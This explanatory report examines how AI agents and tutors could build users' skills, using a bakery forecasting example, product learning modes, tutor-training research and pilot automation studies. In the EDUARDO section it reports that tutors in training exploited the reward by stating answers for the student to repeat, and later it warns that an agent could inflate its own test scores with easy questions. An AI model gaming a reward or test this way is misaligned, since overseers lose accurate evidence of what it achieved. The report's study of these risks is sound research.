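A third option is to explain a choice. This takes the agent little effort, but the user can easily skip the explanation. In Li's study, an assistant that explained the position was associated with better results, but some of those explanations probably came in reply to people who were already thinking hard. Li and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of 64 studies, which found that prompting learners to explain the material themselves improved learning moderately. Learners' own explanations sometimes worked better than explanations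 they were given. An agent could therefore ask the owner why a late payment affects week three and then correct her answer. This would take her a minute or two longer than reading the agent's explanation.

*Informal learning emerges in everyday human–LLM interaction* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 128,569 public chatbot conversations about coding and writing, and found that users tested, revised or extended ideas in 4.9% of their messages. Such messages were more common when the assistant gave feedback or explanations. With feedback, the difference was 14.7 percentage points in conversations that users had presented as learning and 6.7 points in others. Questions from the assistant had a weaker or even negative association with them.

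That finding raises doubts about chatbots that teach mainly by asking questions. But Chen and colleagues measured what people wrote, not what they learned. Feedback may also be mostly a sign that the user was already working, rather than the cause of that work, since an assistant can give feedback only when the user has produced something to comment on. An assistant can get that material by asking the user to make an attempt first.

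Chen and colleagues also found more of this thinking in coding than in writing. They suggest that code makes mistakes visible because a program fails when something is wrong, while a user can accept a new draft of a letter without saying what was wrong with the old one. A forecast is more like the letter because it looks just as neat with a wrong payment date, so the agent has to go back later and show the owner where the forecast went wrong.

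Quizzing the user after a task can teach as well as test, because recalling something strengthens the memory of it. Like any test of learning, the quiz should come after a delay. Ideally, a trial would test quizzing separately from the other techniques. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (2026) describes a school experiment with this kind of design. It randomly varied whether more than 6,000 pupils had AI help and, separately, whether they had to master a topic before moving on. A week later, the pupils took a test on material they had practised and material they hadn't.

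The last technique is to withdraw help as the user improves. *AgentBnB* (Anwar and Liu, 2025) is a cybersecurity game in which a learner investigates an attack with AI teammates, who help less as she shows signs of mastery. Their instructions list eight steps of increasing help. The teammates first wait and watch, then ask the learner to explain her choice, and later offer clues and partial solutions. They reveal the full solution only when she has met the objectives or the session ends.

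Only four graduate students tried the game, and they did so well on the knowledge quiz that it couldn't detect any improvement. The game also relies on a language model to judge when someone has mastered a skill, which the experiment by Hou and colleagues showed to be difficult even within a single task. Setting a fixed date for working without help is cruder, but it doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

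### How current products teach

The large AI companies offer learning modes that use several of these techniques. Most are in chatbots, but Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, both teaches and does the user's work.

| Mode | What the user has to do | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|
| Study mode in ChatGPT | Say what she knows or which step she would try next, and answer quiz questions | Explains in stages, gives feedback and draws on notes she uploads |
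| Learning style in the Claude app | Work towards her own answer | Guides her with questions |
| Learning style in Claude Code | Write a few lines of code where there is a real design decision | Writes the rest and explains its choices |
| Guided Learning in Gemini | Answer open-ended questions | Sets out a study plan, breaks problems into steps and checks that she is following |

OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025) says that, at launch, ChatGPT's study mode ran on written instructions to the model, which OpenAI had prepared with teachers and other experts. OpenAI accepted that this would make the mode somewhat inconsistent, and planned to train its teaching behaviour into the company's main models later. The current help page, *Using study mode in ChatGPT*, still warns that the mode sometimes gives a direct answer. If memory is on, the mode can take account of the user's goals and previously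 studied topics.

Study mode works only in regular conversations, not in ChatGPT's Projects, where people keep the chats and files for ongoing work, so the bakery owner couldn't use it in a project that held her accounts. Parents can schedule hours when a teenager's new chats start in study mode, and some universities can make it compulsory. Everyone else can turn it off at any time.

Anthropic first offered its chatbot's Learning style to universities, and Engadget's *Anthropic brings Claude's learning mode to regular users and devs* reports that the company later opened it to everyone. Users pick the style from a menu, and the chatbot tries to lead them to a solution with questions. The University of Pittsburgh tells students in a guide to expect this to take longer than getting a quick answer.

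Google's *Guided Learning in Gemini* says that the company developed a family of teaching models called LearnLM and then built their abilities into Gemini. Google's *How Gemini's Guided Learning can help you study more effectively* says that Guided Learning will do homework with a student but not for her. It can also take her through fixing a faulty program.

A randomized trial tested Guided Learning with 1,763 pupils in Sierra Leone. According to Google, using it for at least 12 hours over eight weeks moved a typical pupil from the 50th to the 64th percentile in mathematics. That is a gain of about 0.36 standard deviations. A school shouldn't expect the same gain from simply making the mode available, because the figure is for pupils who used it that much. The pupils were also there to learn mathematics, whereas someone who asks an agent for a forecast may just need it by a deadline.

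Claude Code comes closest to a skill-building agent. Anthropic's *Output styles* describes two styles that teach. In the Explanatory style, the agent does the whole job and adds short notes, headed "Insight", that explain its choices. In the Learning style, it handles the routine parts but asks the user to write some of the code where a decision has more than one reasonable answer, such as how to handle errors. It marks the place in the file, tells the user what it has already built, what to write and what to consider, and then waits. After the user has written the code, the agent comments on it once and continues.

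This is a good model for a personal agent because the agent still does most of the work, and the user makes a decision instead of typing. But the agent chooses the step by whether the decision is interesting, without considering what she already knows, so an expert who has handled a thousand errors may get the same request as a beginner. Anthropic's documentation doesn't mention a later test or a plan to reduce help. The style also requires her to be present, but many people would like an agent to work while they sleep.

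Both companies' instructions are also easy to get around. Anthropic says that nothing enforces an output style, and for anything that must happen every time it recommends hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set points. Output styles also don't reach most subagents, the additional agents that Claude Code starts to handle parts of a job. If a user wants to be sure that she answers before she sees the agent's estimate, the software should hide the estimate until she has answered, instead of relying on the model to follow an instruction.

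*LearnAdapt Praxis* (Kadir, 2026) describes a workplace training tool that works this way. An adult learner starts by writing a response to a problem, which the software saves and locks before she can get any coaching. It then keeps every numbered version of her work and every hint. At the end she gets a new problem, and the server blocks coaching and access to her earlier work until she submits a response.

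Kadir acknowledges that Praxis can't stop a learner from opening a different chatbot in another window. He tested it with 120 scripted run-throughs and no learners, so the results show that the locks and records work as intended, but not that anyone learns from them. A personal agent would still need records like these because, unlike a finished document, they show what the user did before getting help and what she did after.

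### Six months of bakery forecasts

The illustrative schedule below combines these techniques for the bakery owner. By the earlier estimates, it takes her 4 hours and 40 minutes over six months, compared with 30 minutes for approving a task agent's forecasts and 18 hours for making them all by hand.

| Month | What the owner does | What the agent does | What the agent records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Predicts when the cafés will pay, and says week two | Fills in everything else, then shows that they usually paid two weeks late last year and that this would overdraw her in week three | Her first answer, its own estimate (week four) and the explanation it gave |
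| 2 | Predicts the shop's takings for each week | Fills in everything else, then shows the same weeks last year | Her first answers, which are within 5% of its own |
| 3 | Predicts the cafés' payments again and fills in the last two weekly balances | Fills in the first two balances and gives a hint when she asks | Her first answers and the one hint she used |
| 4 | Decides whether to buy a £3,000 mixer in week two or week four, and says why | Gives its own recommendation after she has answered | Her choice, and whether her reason mentions the lowest balance of the month |
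| 5 | Predicts the cafés' payments for this month and three past months, then fills in all four balances | Gives no hints until she has answered | Three of four predictions right without help, and all the balances right |
| 6 | Fills in the whole table, including the first repayment on a new loan | Makes its own forecast but hides it until she has finished | Her result for each line, as a measure of unassisted performance |

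Even when the owner makes the forecast herself, the agent always makes its own, so that her practice mistakes never reach the bank. If the dates in the two forecasts differ, it shows her both dates and tells her which one the finished forecast uses. Correcting her date silently would hide the mistake from her.

The agent spends most of her time on the cafés because hints improve her answers most there. Takings come up only once in the first five months because her first answers about them were already good. She doesn't add up the wages until month six. She gets less help with the cafés each time, from a full explanation in month one to a single hint in month three and no help before she answers in month five.

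The records are of little use without the actual results, so the agent adds them when the money arrives. Suppose the cafés pay in week three of the first month. The owner's forecast was a week too early and the agent's was a week too late. The agent should record both mistakes, because the owner also needs to learn how far to trust it. Such a record might have prevented the BCG consultants' overconfidence in GPT-4.

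Her correct answer in month three came after a hint, so the agent doesn't count it towards her unassisted performance. At month five, she has three successes and one miss, which is promising but not enough for the agent to stop asking.

Month six is a test of whether she can handle something new. Suppose she starts with £6,000. The shop takes £5,200 a week, wages and ingredients cost £5,500 a week, and rent of £2,500 is due in week one. The cafés owe £5,000, which she correctly expects in week three. The first loan repayment of £1,500 is due in week two, but she assumes it is due at the end of the month and enters it in week four.

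| Balance at the end of | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her forecast | £3,200 | £2,900 | £7,600 | £5,800 |
| Correct forecast | £3,200 | £1,400 | £6,100 | £5,800 |

Her final balance is right, so checking only the last figure would miss the error. In week two she has less than half the money she expects, and a late delivery of takings or an unexpected repair could overdraw her account. The agent records that she can predict the cafés and work out the balances, but that she assumed a due date without checking it. It corrects the forecast, shows her the loan agreement, and in month seven asks her for the dates of the fixed payments.

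## How can a model be trained and tested to build skills?

The learning modes in current products rely mostly on written instructions, which a model doesn't always follow. Developers can also train the model to teach by rewarding it when a learner does better without help. Researchers have done this with maths tutors that practise on a simulated student, and one of these tutors explains less and asks the student for more reasoning. Nobody has shown that such tutors teach people more. It is also hard to tell whether an agent already in use builds its user's skills, because companies' records show what people do with AI but very little of what they can do alone.

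### Why training on approval favours answers

Chatbots learn partly from people's approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two replies to the same message and pick the better one. Developers train a second model to predict these choices, then train the chatbot to write replies that the second model scores highly.

Suppose a rater compares two replies to the bakery owner's request for a March forecast. One is a finished forecast, and the other asks when she expects the cafés to pay. The rater will probably prefer the forecast, since that's what she asked for. Even if the question would have helped her spot a mistake in June, the rater would never find out, and the chatbot would get no credit for asking it. Ratings from the owner herself would have the same problem, because she would also give them in March.

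Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, give this as one reason why language models answer when they should teach. Another is that the text models first learn from contains many questions followed by answers. Both reasons are plausible, but the paper doesn't compare models trained with and without approval ratings.

Older models often gave away the solution when tutoring. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) had models tutor a simulated student in maths. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, gave away the solution in 61% of dialogues, and OpenAI's GPT-4o did so in 35%. Newer models hold back better when told to tutor. In later tests by Macina and colleagues, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave away the solution in only 5% of dialogues. This helps schools that set up a tutor, but the bakery owner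 asks for a forecast without telling the agent to hold anything back.

### TutorRL: a reward with a penalty for telling

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues built one of the first systems to train a tutor on whole conversations, later known as TutorRL. The tutor was a small version of Qwen, and the student was Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. After each conversation, the student tried the same problem several more times with the conversation still in view. Another model judged whether the tutor had leaked the answer and whether it had been helpful. The reward was

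reward = student's share of correct answers − λ, if a judge rejects the conversation

where λ is a penalty that the researchers choose. Without it, the best strategy is to tell the student the answer. Suppose the student gets 95% right after being told and 60% right after being guided. With λ = 0.3, telling still earns more (0.65 against 0.60). With λ = 0.5, it earns less (0.45 against 0.60).

| Penalty λ | Rise in the student's success rate | Dialogues in which the tutor gave away the solution |
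|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36 points | 90% |
| 0.5 | 31 points | 25% |
| 0.75 | 25 points | 11% |
| 1.0 | 25 points | 18% |
| 1.25 | 29 points | 15% |
| 1.5 | 21 points | 5% |

Success on the same problem is a poor measure of teaching. In the first row, the tutor nearly always gave the solution away, and the student improved most because it only had to copy. Higher penalties made the tutor give away fewer solutions, though unevenly, and usually lowered the student's success. Withholding the solution doesn't guarantee good teaching either. A version of Google's LearnLM gave away the solution in only 1% of dialogues, but it raised the student's success by just 4 points.

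Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues also tried the simpler method of training the tutor to imitate good conversations. That tutor still gave away 36% of solutions, and its own score on a standard set of maths problems fell by about 9 points. Reinforcement learning mostly avoided this drop in score. The researchers acknowledge that a proper test of learning would be given later, with different problems, and that they hadn't tried their tutors on real students.

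### How EDUARDO measures learning

Macina and colleagues changed the test. Their system, EDUARDO, uses 8,671 pairs of similar problems. One problem in a pair asks for the sum of the prime factors of 85,085, for example, and the other asks the same about 34,034. The method is the same, but the answers are 53 and 50, so copying the first answer is no use on the second. Each round of training works as follows:

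1. Before any tutoring, the student tries the second problem 16 times. Its share of correct answers is the starting score.
2. The tutor and student discuss the first problem, in up to about 20 messages.
3. The software replaces everything the tutor wrote with the word "(hidden)".
4. The student tries the second problem another 16 times, and can look back only at its own messages.

The reward is based on the gain as a share of the room for improvement:

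gain = (later score − starting score) / (1 − starting score)

If the student's score rises from 0.25 to 0.55, the gain is 0.30 / 0.75 = 0.40. A rise from 0.10 to 0.46 on a harder problem also gives 0.40, so the tutor can earn as much reward on hard problems as on easy ones. If the score falls, the reward is the change in score, which is negative.

The tutor keeps this reward only if it passes two pass-or-fail checks. Everything it tells the student must be correct, and it must not hand over the solution. A judge model votes three times on each check. The tutor fails the second check if it names the key method before the student has tried anything, or if it does the important step inside a question, such as "what do you get when you factor out x?" If the tutor fails either check, the reward is −0.2, however much the student gained. In TutorRL, a large enough gain could outweigh the penalty.

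EDUARDO also reduces the reward for long messages, which discourages lecturing. The tutor can use about 150 tokens (words or pieces of words) per message without a penalty. If every message were 300 tokens long, a gain of 0.40 would count as 0.20.

### What the tutor learned, and what it stopped doing

Macina and colleagues removed parts from a small version of EDUARDO one at a time to find out what each contributed. They also used a model trained to score teaching quality to compare the tutors' replies with real teachers' replies from recorded dialogues.

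| Version | Simulated gain | Dialogues in which the tutor gave away the solution | Replies scored above the human teacher's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.25 | 31% | 78% |
| Without the two gates | 0.23 | 61% | 65% |
| Without hiding the tutor's words | 0.24 | 13% | 65% |
| Without a new problem in the test | 0.23 | 47% | 56% |

The 13% is unreliable because more than a quarter of that tutor's messages were empty, and an empty message can't give away the solution. Without the gates, the tutor gave away the solution about twice as often, yet the student gained almost exactly as much. The researchers conclude that the hidden-words test removes the reward for giving away the solution but doesn't penalize it, so training doesn't discourage the tutor from doing it.

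Hiding the tutor's words also leaves a loophole, because if the tutor states a method and the student repeats it, the method stays in the student's own messages. During development, the researchers found tutors giving the answer and asking the student to say it back, which the final judge rejects.

Training also changed how the largest version of the tutor taught. This version has 27 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The table shows what share of its teaching moves were of each kind in simulated lessons that weren't used in training.

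| Tutor's move | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining | 18.5% | 3.9% |
| Supplying answers | 15.5% | 2.2% |
| Asking guiding questions | 23.2% | 41.4% |
| Asking the student to justify an answer | 9.0% | 21.8% |

The tutor explains less and supplies fewer answers because of the gates. It also asks for justification more often, although neither the gain nor the gates directly reward this. Macina and colleagues suggest that a student who writes out its reasoning has something useful to look back on in the test. But the tutor's instructions during training already said that students remember best what they work out and put into their own words, so training may have only made the tutor follow that advice more closely.

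The trained tutor also stopped setting independent work. Such work is a form of fading, the gradual withdrawal of help, and its benefit appears on later problems, but each round of training ends after one problem. A personal agent trained this way would therefore never learn to reduce its help. To reward fading, developers would have to measure the user's gain after a series of forecasts instead of after one conversation.

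The handover gate would also need to change, since the owner's agent has to deliver a finished forecast. The gate could apply only to the decision the agent leaves to her. The agent would fail if it revealed the cafés' likely payment date before she answered, but it could fill in the wages without penalty.

### The student was a frozen language model

All of EDUARDO's gains were measured in a simulated student, a copy of Llama-3.1-8B whose parameters never change. A lesson only gives it more text to read. During the test it can read what it wrote in the lesson, but not what the tutor wrote. A bakery owner making a forecast in June may have no notes from March. The simulated student also can't forget, get bored or switch the tutor off.

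Using this model as the student makes sense because the researchers didn't tell it to act confused, so its mistakes are its own, and because they measured its starting score before the tutor could influence it. But they acknowledge that the simulated gain is a weak way to compare tutors. Two tutors that gave away the solution in 83% and 93% of dialogues still produced gains of 0.13 and 0.14, about half of EDUARDO's. Much of the gain must therefore come from the student's own attempts. One of those two tutors, TutorRL, did no better by this measure than the untrained model it started from.

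A more realistic simulated student might help. In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained simulated students on records of real people playing chess, writing English as a second language or doing maths. They first trained a model on many people's records, then adjusted a copy to each person. In chess, the copies chose the same move as the real player 51% of the time, compared with 23% for GPT-5.4 when it was told to imitate the player. This suggests that asking a chatbot to play a struggling student is a poor substitute for training on data from real students.

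The copies also switched to the correct move after 91% of the tutor's hints. Yang and colleagues treat a higher figure as better, but real players often ignore or misunderstand advice, and testing a tutor on students who learn from nearly every hint makes even a poor tutor look effective.

They then used a general version of the simulated student to train a chess tutor. Competitive players judged 90% of its replies free of misleading errors, up from 76% before this training. But the training also rewarded the tutor directly for describing the board correctly and for using the intended teaching style, so the improvement can't be attributed to the simulated student alone. Nobody tested whether the tutor's advice improved anyone's chess.

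The best evidence from real learners comes from a different use of reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm chooses the practice problems. In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Chung, Zhang and colleagues tested this in a five-month Python course in ten Taipei high schools. Every student had the same chatbot. The algorithm picked the difficulty of each problem for a randomly chosen half of the students, and the others got a fixed sequence from easy to hard. It estimated each student's starting level, likely ceiling and speed of learning, partly from how many serious attempts the student made and what they asked the chatbot. It then simulated many sequences of problems, assigned the next problem from the best one, and planned again.

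On a written exam without AI, the students with the algorithm scored 0.15 standard deviations higher, enough to move a typical student from the 50th to about the 56th percentile. The analysis covers 770 of the 1,047 participants, because Chung and colleagues excluded dropouts, students flagged for cheating and some others. The gain is modest, but unlike the simulated results, it was measured on a test without help after months of learning. It seems to have come mainly from students engaging more with the practice, an effect that a frozen model can't show. The same approach could help an agent choose which line of the forecast to leave to the owner each month.

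### Training an assistant to leave the decisions to people

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) uses another objective, which doesn't require the assistant to know what the person is trying to do. It is based on empowerment, a measure of how much a person's next action can change what happens afterwards. Someone typing a routine line of code has little empowerment because the line is easy to predict, while someone choosing how the program should work has a lot. The assistant should therefore write the predictable code and stop when the person has a choice to make.

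The training needs only existing programs. In each one, the software picks a point, and a language model estimates the probability of what the programmer wrote next. The assistant learns to write the longest stretch whose probability stays above a threshold. If the next four pieces of text have probabilities of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.60, the first three have a combined probability of 0.91 and all four have a combined probability of 0.55. With a threshold of 0.8, the assistant learns to write three pieces and stop.

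Ellis and colleagues tested the empowerment assistant with 18 programmers, who worked alone for 25 minutes and then for 15 minutes each with it and with an untrained assistant that wrote short suggestions. Fourteen preferred the empowerment assistant. The programmers accepted 8.1% of its suggestions and 6.2% of the untrained assistant's, and they deleted less of what they accepted from the empowerment assistant. When a language model played the programmer, the method nearly tripled the share of problems solved compared with ordinary training on the same data.

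None of these measures shows whether the programmers could do more without the assistant. Empowerment measures what someone can do next with the assistant still available, so an assistant can score well even if its user depends on it permanently. The threshold also depends on what a language model can predict, regardless of what the user knows. A beginner may need to practise the lines that the model predicts easily. If the assistant wrote those lines for her, she would write programs faster but be no better at writing them by the end of the study.

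The method still suits a personal agent better than training it to finish everything. In the bakery forecast, rent and wages are predictable, so the agent would fill them in, then stop so the owner can enter the cafés' payment date. But if she wrongly answers "week two" every month, an agent trained to copy her would eventually fill in that answer for her, and she would lose the one decision from which she could learn. Ellis and colleagues suggest that agents could take predictable actions automatically. This is sensible for saving time, but to build her skill, the agent also needs to check whether her usual answer is right.

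### What a benchmark of teaching can detect

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) scores AI assistants on six kinds of behaviour that support people's control over their own lives. It tests one of these, "encourage learning", with 500 messages written by a language model. In a typical message, a statistics student asks why a measure of fit keeps falling as she adds variables, and wants the assistant to guide her without explaining directly. Another model marks each reply, deducting points from 10.

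| Fault in the reply | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Gives the final answer or a complete solution | 7 |
| Gives a method that needs no thought from the user | 5 |
| Asks no guiding questions | 4 |
| Leaves out background that the user needs | 4 |
| Doesn't help her continue learning or apply the idea later | 2 |
| Is confusing or at the wrong level | 2 |

A reply can't score below zero. The average across 25 models was 33.5%, and Claude 4.1 Opus scored highest, at 62%. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones. The judging is also somewhat uncertain, since two strong models agreed less on this behaviour than on any of the other five.

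The test mainly measures whether an assistant follows a request to teach, which is useful because most of the models failed to do so reliably. But the user in each message has already asked for guidance without the answer, and the bakery owner wouldn't ask for that. The benchmark also scores only one reply, so an agent that asks for her payment date and then shows its own estimate would score differently depending on which message the judge saw. No learner takes part, so the benchmark can't detect when a reply full of good questions teaches nothing. Sturgeon and colleagues advise developers to use the score for diagnosis, not as a target.

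### Why usage logs can't show whether skills are forming

AI companies have far more data on real use than any experiment could collect. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* argues that this data shows much more about how people use the skills they already have ("stock") than about how they acquire new ones ("formation"), and calls this difference the stock–formation gap. For example, an experienced Python programmer uses existing skills on most days but forms a new one while learning the Trio library.

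A log records the task, the conversation and the result, but not what the person could do alone before or after. If the bakery owner approves a forecast in five minutes, the log looks the same whether she checked the café line carefully or didn't understand it. Anthropic's Economic Index, based on over four million conversations, classifies about 57% as augmentation, in which people work with the AI, and 43% as automation. These labels don't measure learning either, because someone can work closely with an AI for an hour and learn nothing from it.

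The logs also come mostly from skilled work. Across 670 US occupations, the paper finds that average exposure to AI was 12–13% in jobs that usually need a degree and under 1% in jobs that need little preparation. The comparison doesn't measure individual users' skill, but it suggests that good results in usage data are weak evidence about beginners.

Linking chatbot conversations to exam results gives only limited evidence of how AI affects skills. The paper reanalyses a dataset that links 181 university students' chatbot conversations to their grades. The students scored much higher on assignments with AI than on supervised exams without it, but the exams also differed in format, timing and importance, so the gap can't be attributed to AI. The paper proposes a larger study that would link people's records, with their consent, to matching tests without AI, some after a delay and some on new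 problems. Since the effects may be only 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, the study would probably need thousands of people.

### A test the agent could run on itself

A personal agent is well placed to collect the missing evidence, because the same person does the same kind of task with it for years. Suppose that when the bakery owner sets up the agent, she agrees to occasional tests. Each month, there is about a one-in-six chance that the software tests her. In a test month, it picks a line of the forecast at random, and she fills in that line without hints, under the same rules as in month six of the earlier schedule.

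If she chose the line herself, she would probably pick one she knew, and if the agent chose the month, it might test her just after a lesson. The software should also hide the draw from the agent until the test begins, so the agent can't coach her on that line beforehand.

Telling whether teaching had helped one person would take a long time. Suppose it raises her chance of predicting the cafés correctly from 55% to 85%, a large improvement. To have an 80% chance of telling that improvement apart from luck, the agent would need about 35 predictions from before the teaching and 35 from after. At one prediction a month, collecting them would take nearly six years. Practice questions from old bank records would be faster but would take more of her time.

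Developers could get an answer sooner by pooling results from many users. They could randomly assign half of the users who agree to an agent that teaches and the other half to one that only does the task, then test both groups in the same way. Detecting an effect as large as the one in the Taipei schools would take about 700 people in each group, with one test each. The result would apply only to the kind of person who agrees to be tested. It might also understate the benefit of teaching, because answering test questions would help both groups learn.

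Consent has to cover what happens to the test results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* recommends that students be able to opt out without penalty, that researchers keep the data only for a limited time, and that nobody use it for important decisions about an individual. For the bakery owner, this would mean her agent works just as well if she refuses to be tested, and her bank never sees a failed test. An employee whose company provides the agent needs the same protection from her manager.

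Test scores would be a better reward than approval for training the next version of the agent, but the agent could raise its score without teaching anything, for instance by setting a hard question at the start and an easy one at the end. EDUARDO's tutors found similar shortcuts. Separate software should therefore set and mark the questions, using outcomes the agent cannot change, such as the day the cafés' money arrived.

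## Which skills are worth building, and who should choose them?

Even a good test won't show the bakery owner whether a skill was worth learning. Her accounts alone involve dozens of skills, and the skill-building agent takes only about eight more hours of her year than a task agent would, so she has to choose. For most skills, she can compare what the skill saves her with the time it takes to keep. The comparison is hard for skills she would need only if the agent failed badly, because nobody knows how likely that is. Airline regulators have faced the same problem for decades and still don't know how well their solution works.

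### Four reasons to keep a skill

The owner may need a skill as a fallback. If the agent is down on the morning she meets the bank, she has to make the forecast herself or go without. How much this matters depends on how soon she could get help or relearn the skill. In *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, Gan and Gan (2026) model organisations whose staff take over when an automated checker fails. If training takes four periods to have an effect and staff lose 10% of their skill each period, the organisation must start with about 37% more skill than the minimum it needs, or it will fall short before retraining takes effect.

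She also needs some skill to judge the agent's work, and she needs it every month, whereas she may need the fallback once in several years. The education writer Belshaw (2026) points out in *On deskilling, mis-skilling, and never-skilling* that AI usually impresses people less in their own field, where they can see what it got wrong.

Some skills are a foundation for others. Software can work out a weekly balance, but an owner who has never done it will struggle to see why a late payment hurts her in week three. This argument applies to particular skills, though people sometimes stretch it to claim that any mental exercise keeps the mind fit. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) think people could well lose particular skills by offloading to AI, but see less reason to expect it to erode basic cognitive abilities. Research on cognitive training has generally found that people get better at the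 tasks they practise and not much else. If the same is true when people stop practising, someone who gives up long division loses that skill and whatever directly uses it, but not her general ability to think.

The last reason is that the shop owner may value doing the work herself. carlolc lists independence, the pleasure of being good at something and the tie to a craft or tradition. She may want to write the shop's newsletter even if the agent writes a better one, and comparing the two newsletters couldn't show that she is wrong to want that.

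### Skills people can let go

Many people once knew their friends' phone numbers by heart. The human-resources writer Schooling (2026), in *Who's Flying the Plane?*, calls the loss relatively harmless, because her contacts app rarely fails when she needs it. Belshaw argues that some skills deserve to go, and suggests the word "unlearning" for when a person chooses to lose a skill that no longer has any value to them. He leaves open whether someone who gives up long division for a calculator has "unlearned" it or been "deskilled", and supposes the answer depends on who is telling the story. In UNSW BusinessThink's *When AI gets smarter, do humans get dumber?*, Frederik Anseel, dean of the business school at the University of New South Wales, recalls that his father could diagnose a faulty car engine, while he himself can't and has never needed to.

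But Anseel knows this only in hindsight. Belshaw asks how anyone can tell in advance which skills they won't need. His example is pilots, who still need to know how to fly by hand despite autopilot, but may not use that skill until something goes wrong. People therefore can't tell from an ordinary day's work whether they will need a skill again.

Breaking a skill into smaller parts helps show which ones are worth learning. A traveller needs only one or two phone numbers if her phone is stolen, so she can memorise her partner's and doesn't need to learn the rest.

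### A rule for choosing

The reasons for keeping a skill can go into a simple rule:

value of keeping a skill = (chance of having to manage without the agent × loss avoided) + value of catching its errors + what the person would give for the skill itself − cost of practice

The rule has no separate term for foundational skills. If the owner must understand balances to predict the effect of a late payment, she should assess the two skills together, counting their benefits once and including the effort of practising both.

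The table applies the rule to two of her skills, using invented figures for one year. Her time is worth £25 an hour.

| | Predicting when the cafés will pay, and the effect on her balance | Working out her tax bill |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of having to manage without the agent | 25% | 5% |
| Loss avoided if she has the skill | £200 | £300 |
| Chance × loss | £50 | £15 |
| Value of catching the agent's errors | £120 | £10 |
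| What she would give for the skill itself | £30 | £0 |
| Cost of practice | £125 (5 hours) | £300 (12 hours) |
| Value of keeping the skill | **+£75** | **−£275** |

Most of the value of the café skill comes from checking the agent's work. The agent makes two serious mistakes a year about the cafés, and she catches one, which saves her £120. On tax, it makes a serious mistake one year in 20, at a cost of £500. She would catch that mistake 40% of the time, which would save her an average of £10 a year.

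The tax skill isn't worth keeping, even though a wrong tax bill would cost her more than a wrong café date. Tax takes longer to learn, and if the agent fails she can pay an accountant £300. A skill can't save her more than the price of getting someone else to do the job in time. An accountant would be less help with the cafés because he doesn't know which of them pays late.

Suppose an upgrade cuts the agent's serious café mistakes from two a year to one every two years. If she still catches half of them, the value of checking falls from £120 to £30 and the total from £75 to −£15. According to the rule, she should now stop practising.

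Gan and Gan find the same effect in their model of an organisation. While the automated checker works, the organisation detects 99.3% of errors with the best checker and 86.8% with the weakest. With the best checker, it therefore stops routine practice. It foresees the loss of skill but finds that practice costs more than it saves. When the checker first fails, the organisation detects only 21.5% of errors if it had the best checker, compared with 75.0% if it had the weakest. The gap narrows to 6 points within ten periods because retraining starts at once. These figures are illustrative and aren't measurements.

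That conclusion depends on how likely the rare cases are. Suppose there is also a one-in-500 chance each year that she is without the agent in a month when only a good forecast could save the bakery, and she puts that loss at £50,000. That adds £100 and brings the total to £85, so she should keep practising. If the chance is one in 5,000, it adds £10, the total is −£5, and she should stop, but nobody could tell her which chance is right.

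When the answer depends on a number like that, she can set a minimum instead, such as always being able to spot a coming overdraft without help. Gan and Gan try this in their model by requiring the organisation to detect at least half of all errors during any failure. The requirement adds nothing to costs with the two weaker checkers and about 15% with the best one. Under a similar minimum, the owner might practise a few predictions a year even though the rule narrowly favours stopping.

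### Nearly thirty years of asking pilots to fly by hand

In the mid-1990s American Airlines asked one of its captains, Warren Vanderburgh, why so many accidents and violations seemed to involve pilots who depended on automation. Schooling recounts Vanderburgh's 1997 talk, *Children of the Magenta Line*, named after the line that a flight computer draws on the cockpit display for pilots to follow. His team blamed mismanaged automation for 68% of the problems it reviewed. Vanderburgh still wanted pilots to use automation, but he argued that a good pilot picks whichever of three levels suits the moment (flying by hand, the autopilot or the full flight computer). He thought the industry had taught pilots to stay at the highest level.

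In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested which skills pilots had kept. They put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a simulator and switched off different automatic systems. The table shows some of the results.

| What the pilots had to do | Errors |
|---|---|
| Stay on course during arrival, steering by basic instruments | 1 of 48 attempts |
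| Hold the assigned altitude during arrival, steering by basic instruments | 5 of 48 attempts |
| Set the course for the final approach without the flight computer | 4 of 16 pilots |
| Identify the point at which a pilot who can't land must give up the approach | 7 of 16 pilots |
| Fly the published heading after giving up the approach | 6 of 16 pilots |
| Work out that a heading indicator was faulty | 7 of 16 pilots |

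The pilots could mostly still steer, although only two of the 16 said they ever practised with all the aids off. They did much worse at keeping track of where they were, deciding what came next and diagnosing faults. Only one pilot completed the navigation exercise without an error. The pilots knew how to operate the older radio navigation equipment, so forgotten procedures can't explain most of the mistakes.

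If the same is true of accounts, the owner is more likely to lose the ability to spot a wrong forecast than the ability to fill in a table, so her practice should involve judging payment dates and looking for mistakes. Reading and approving the agent's forecast each month may not be enough. In the simulator, pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots might keep their skills by following the automation closely, but acknowledge that it is hard to concentrate on a system that seldom fails.

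The kind of practice also matters. Pilots whose airline training sometimes included practice at recognising odd instrument readings handled the simulated failures no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suspect the training covers only a few familiar failures. An agent that tests the owner with the same late-paying café every time could have the same problem.

The study was small, and nobody had tested these pilots before they began using automation, so it can't show how much skill they had lost. Their steering may also need more practice than these results suggest. *Flying the Needles* (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a manual approach, and Gan and Gan report that recent flying practice predicted the pilots' performance better than total experience did.

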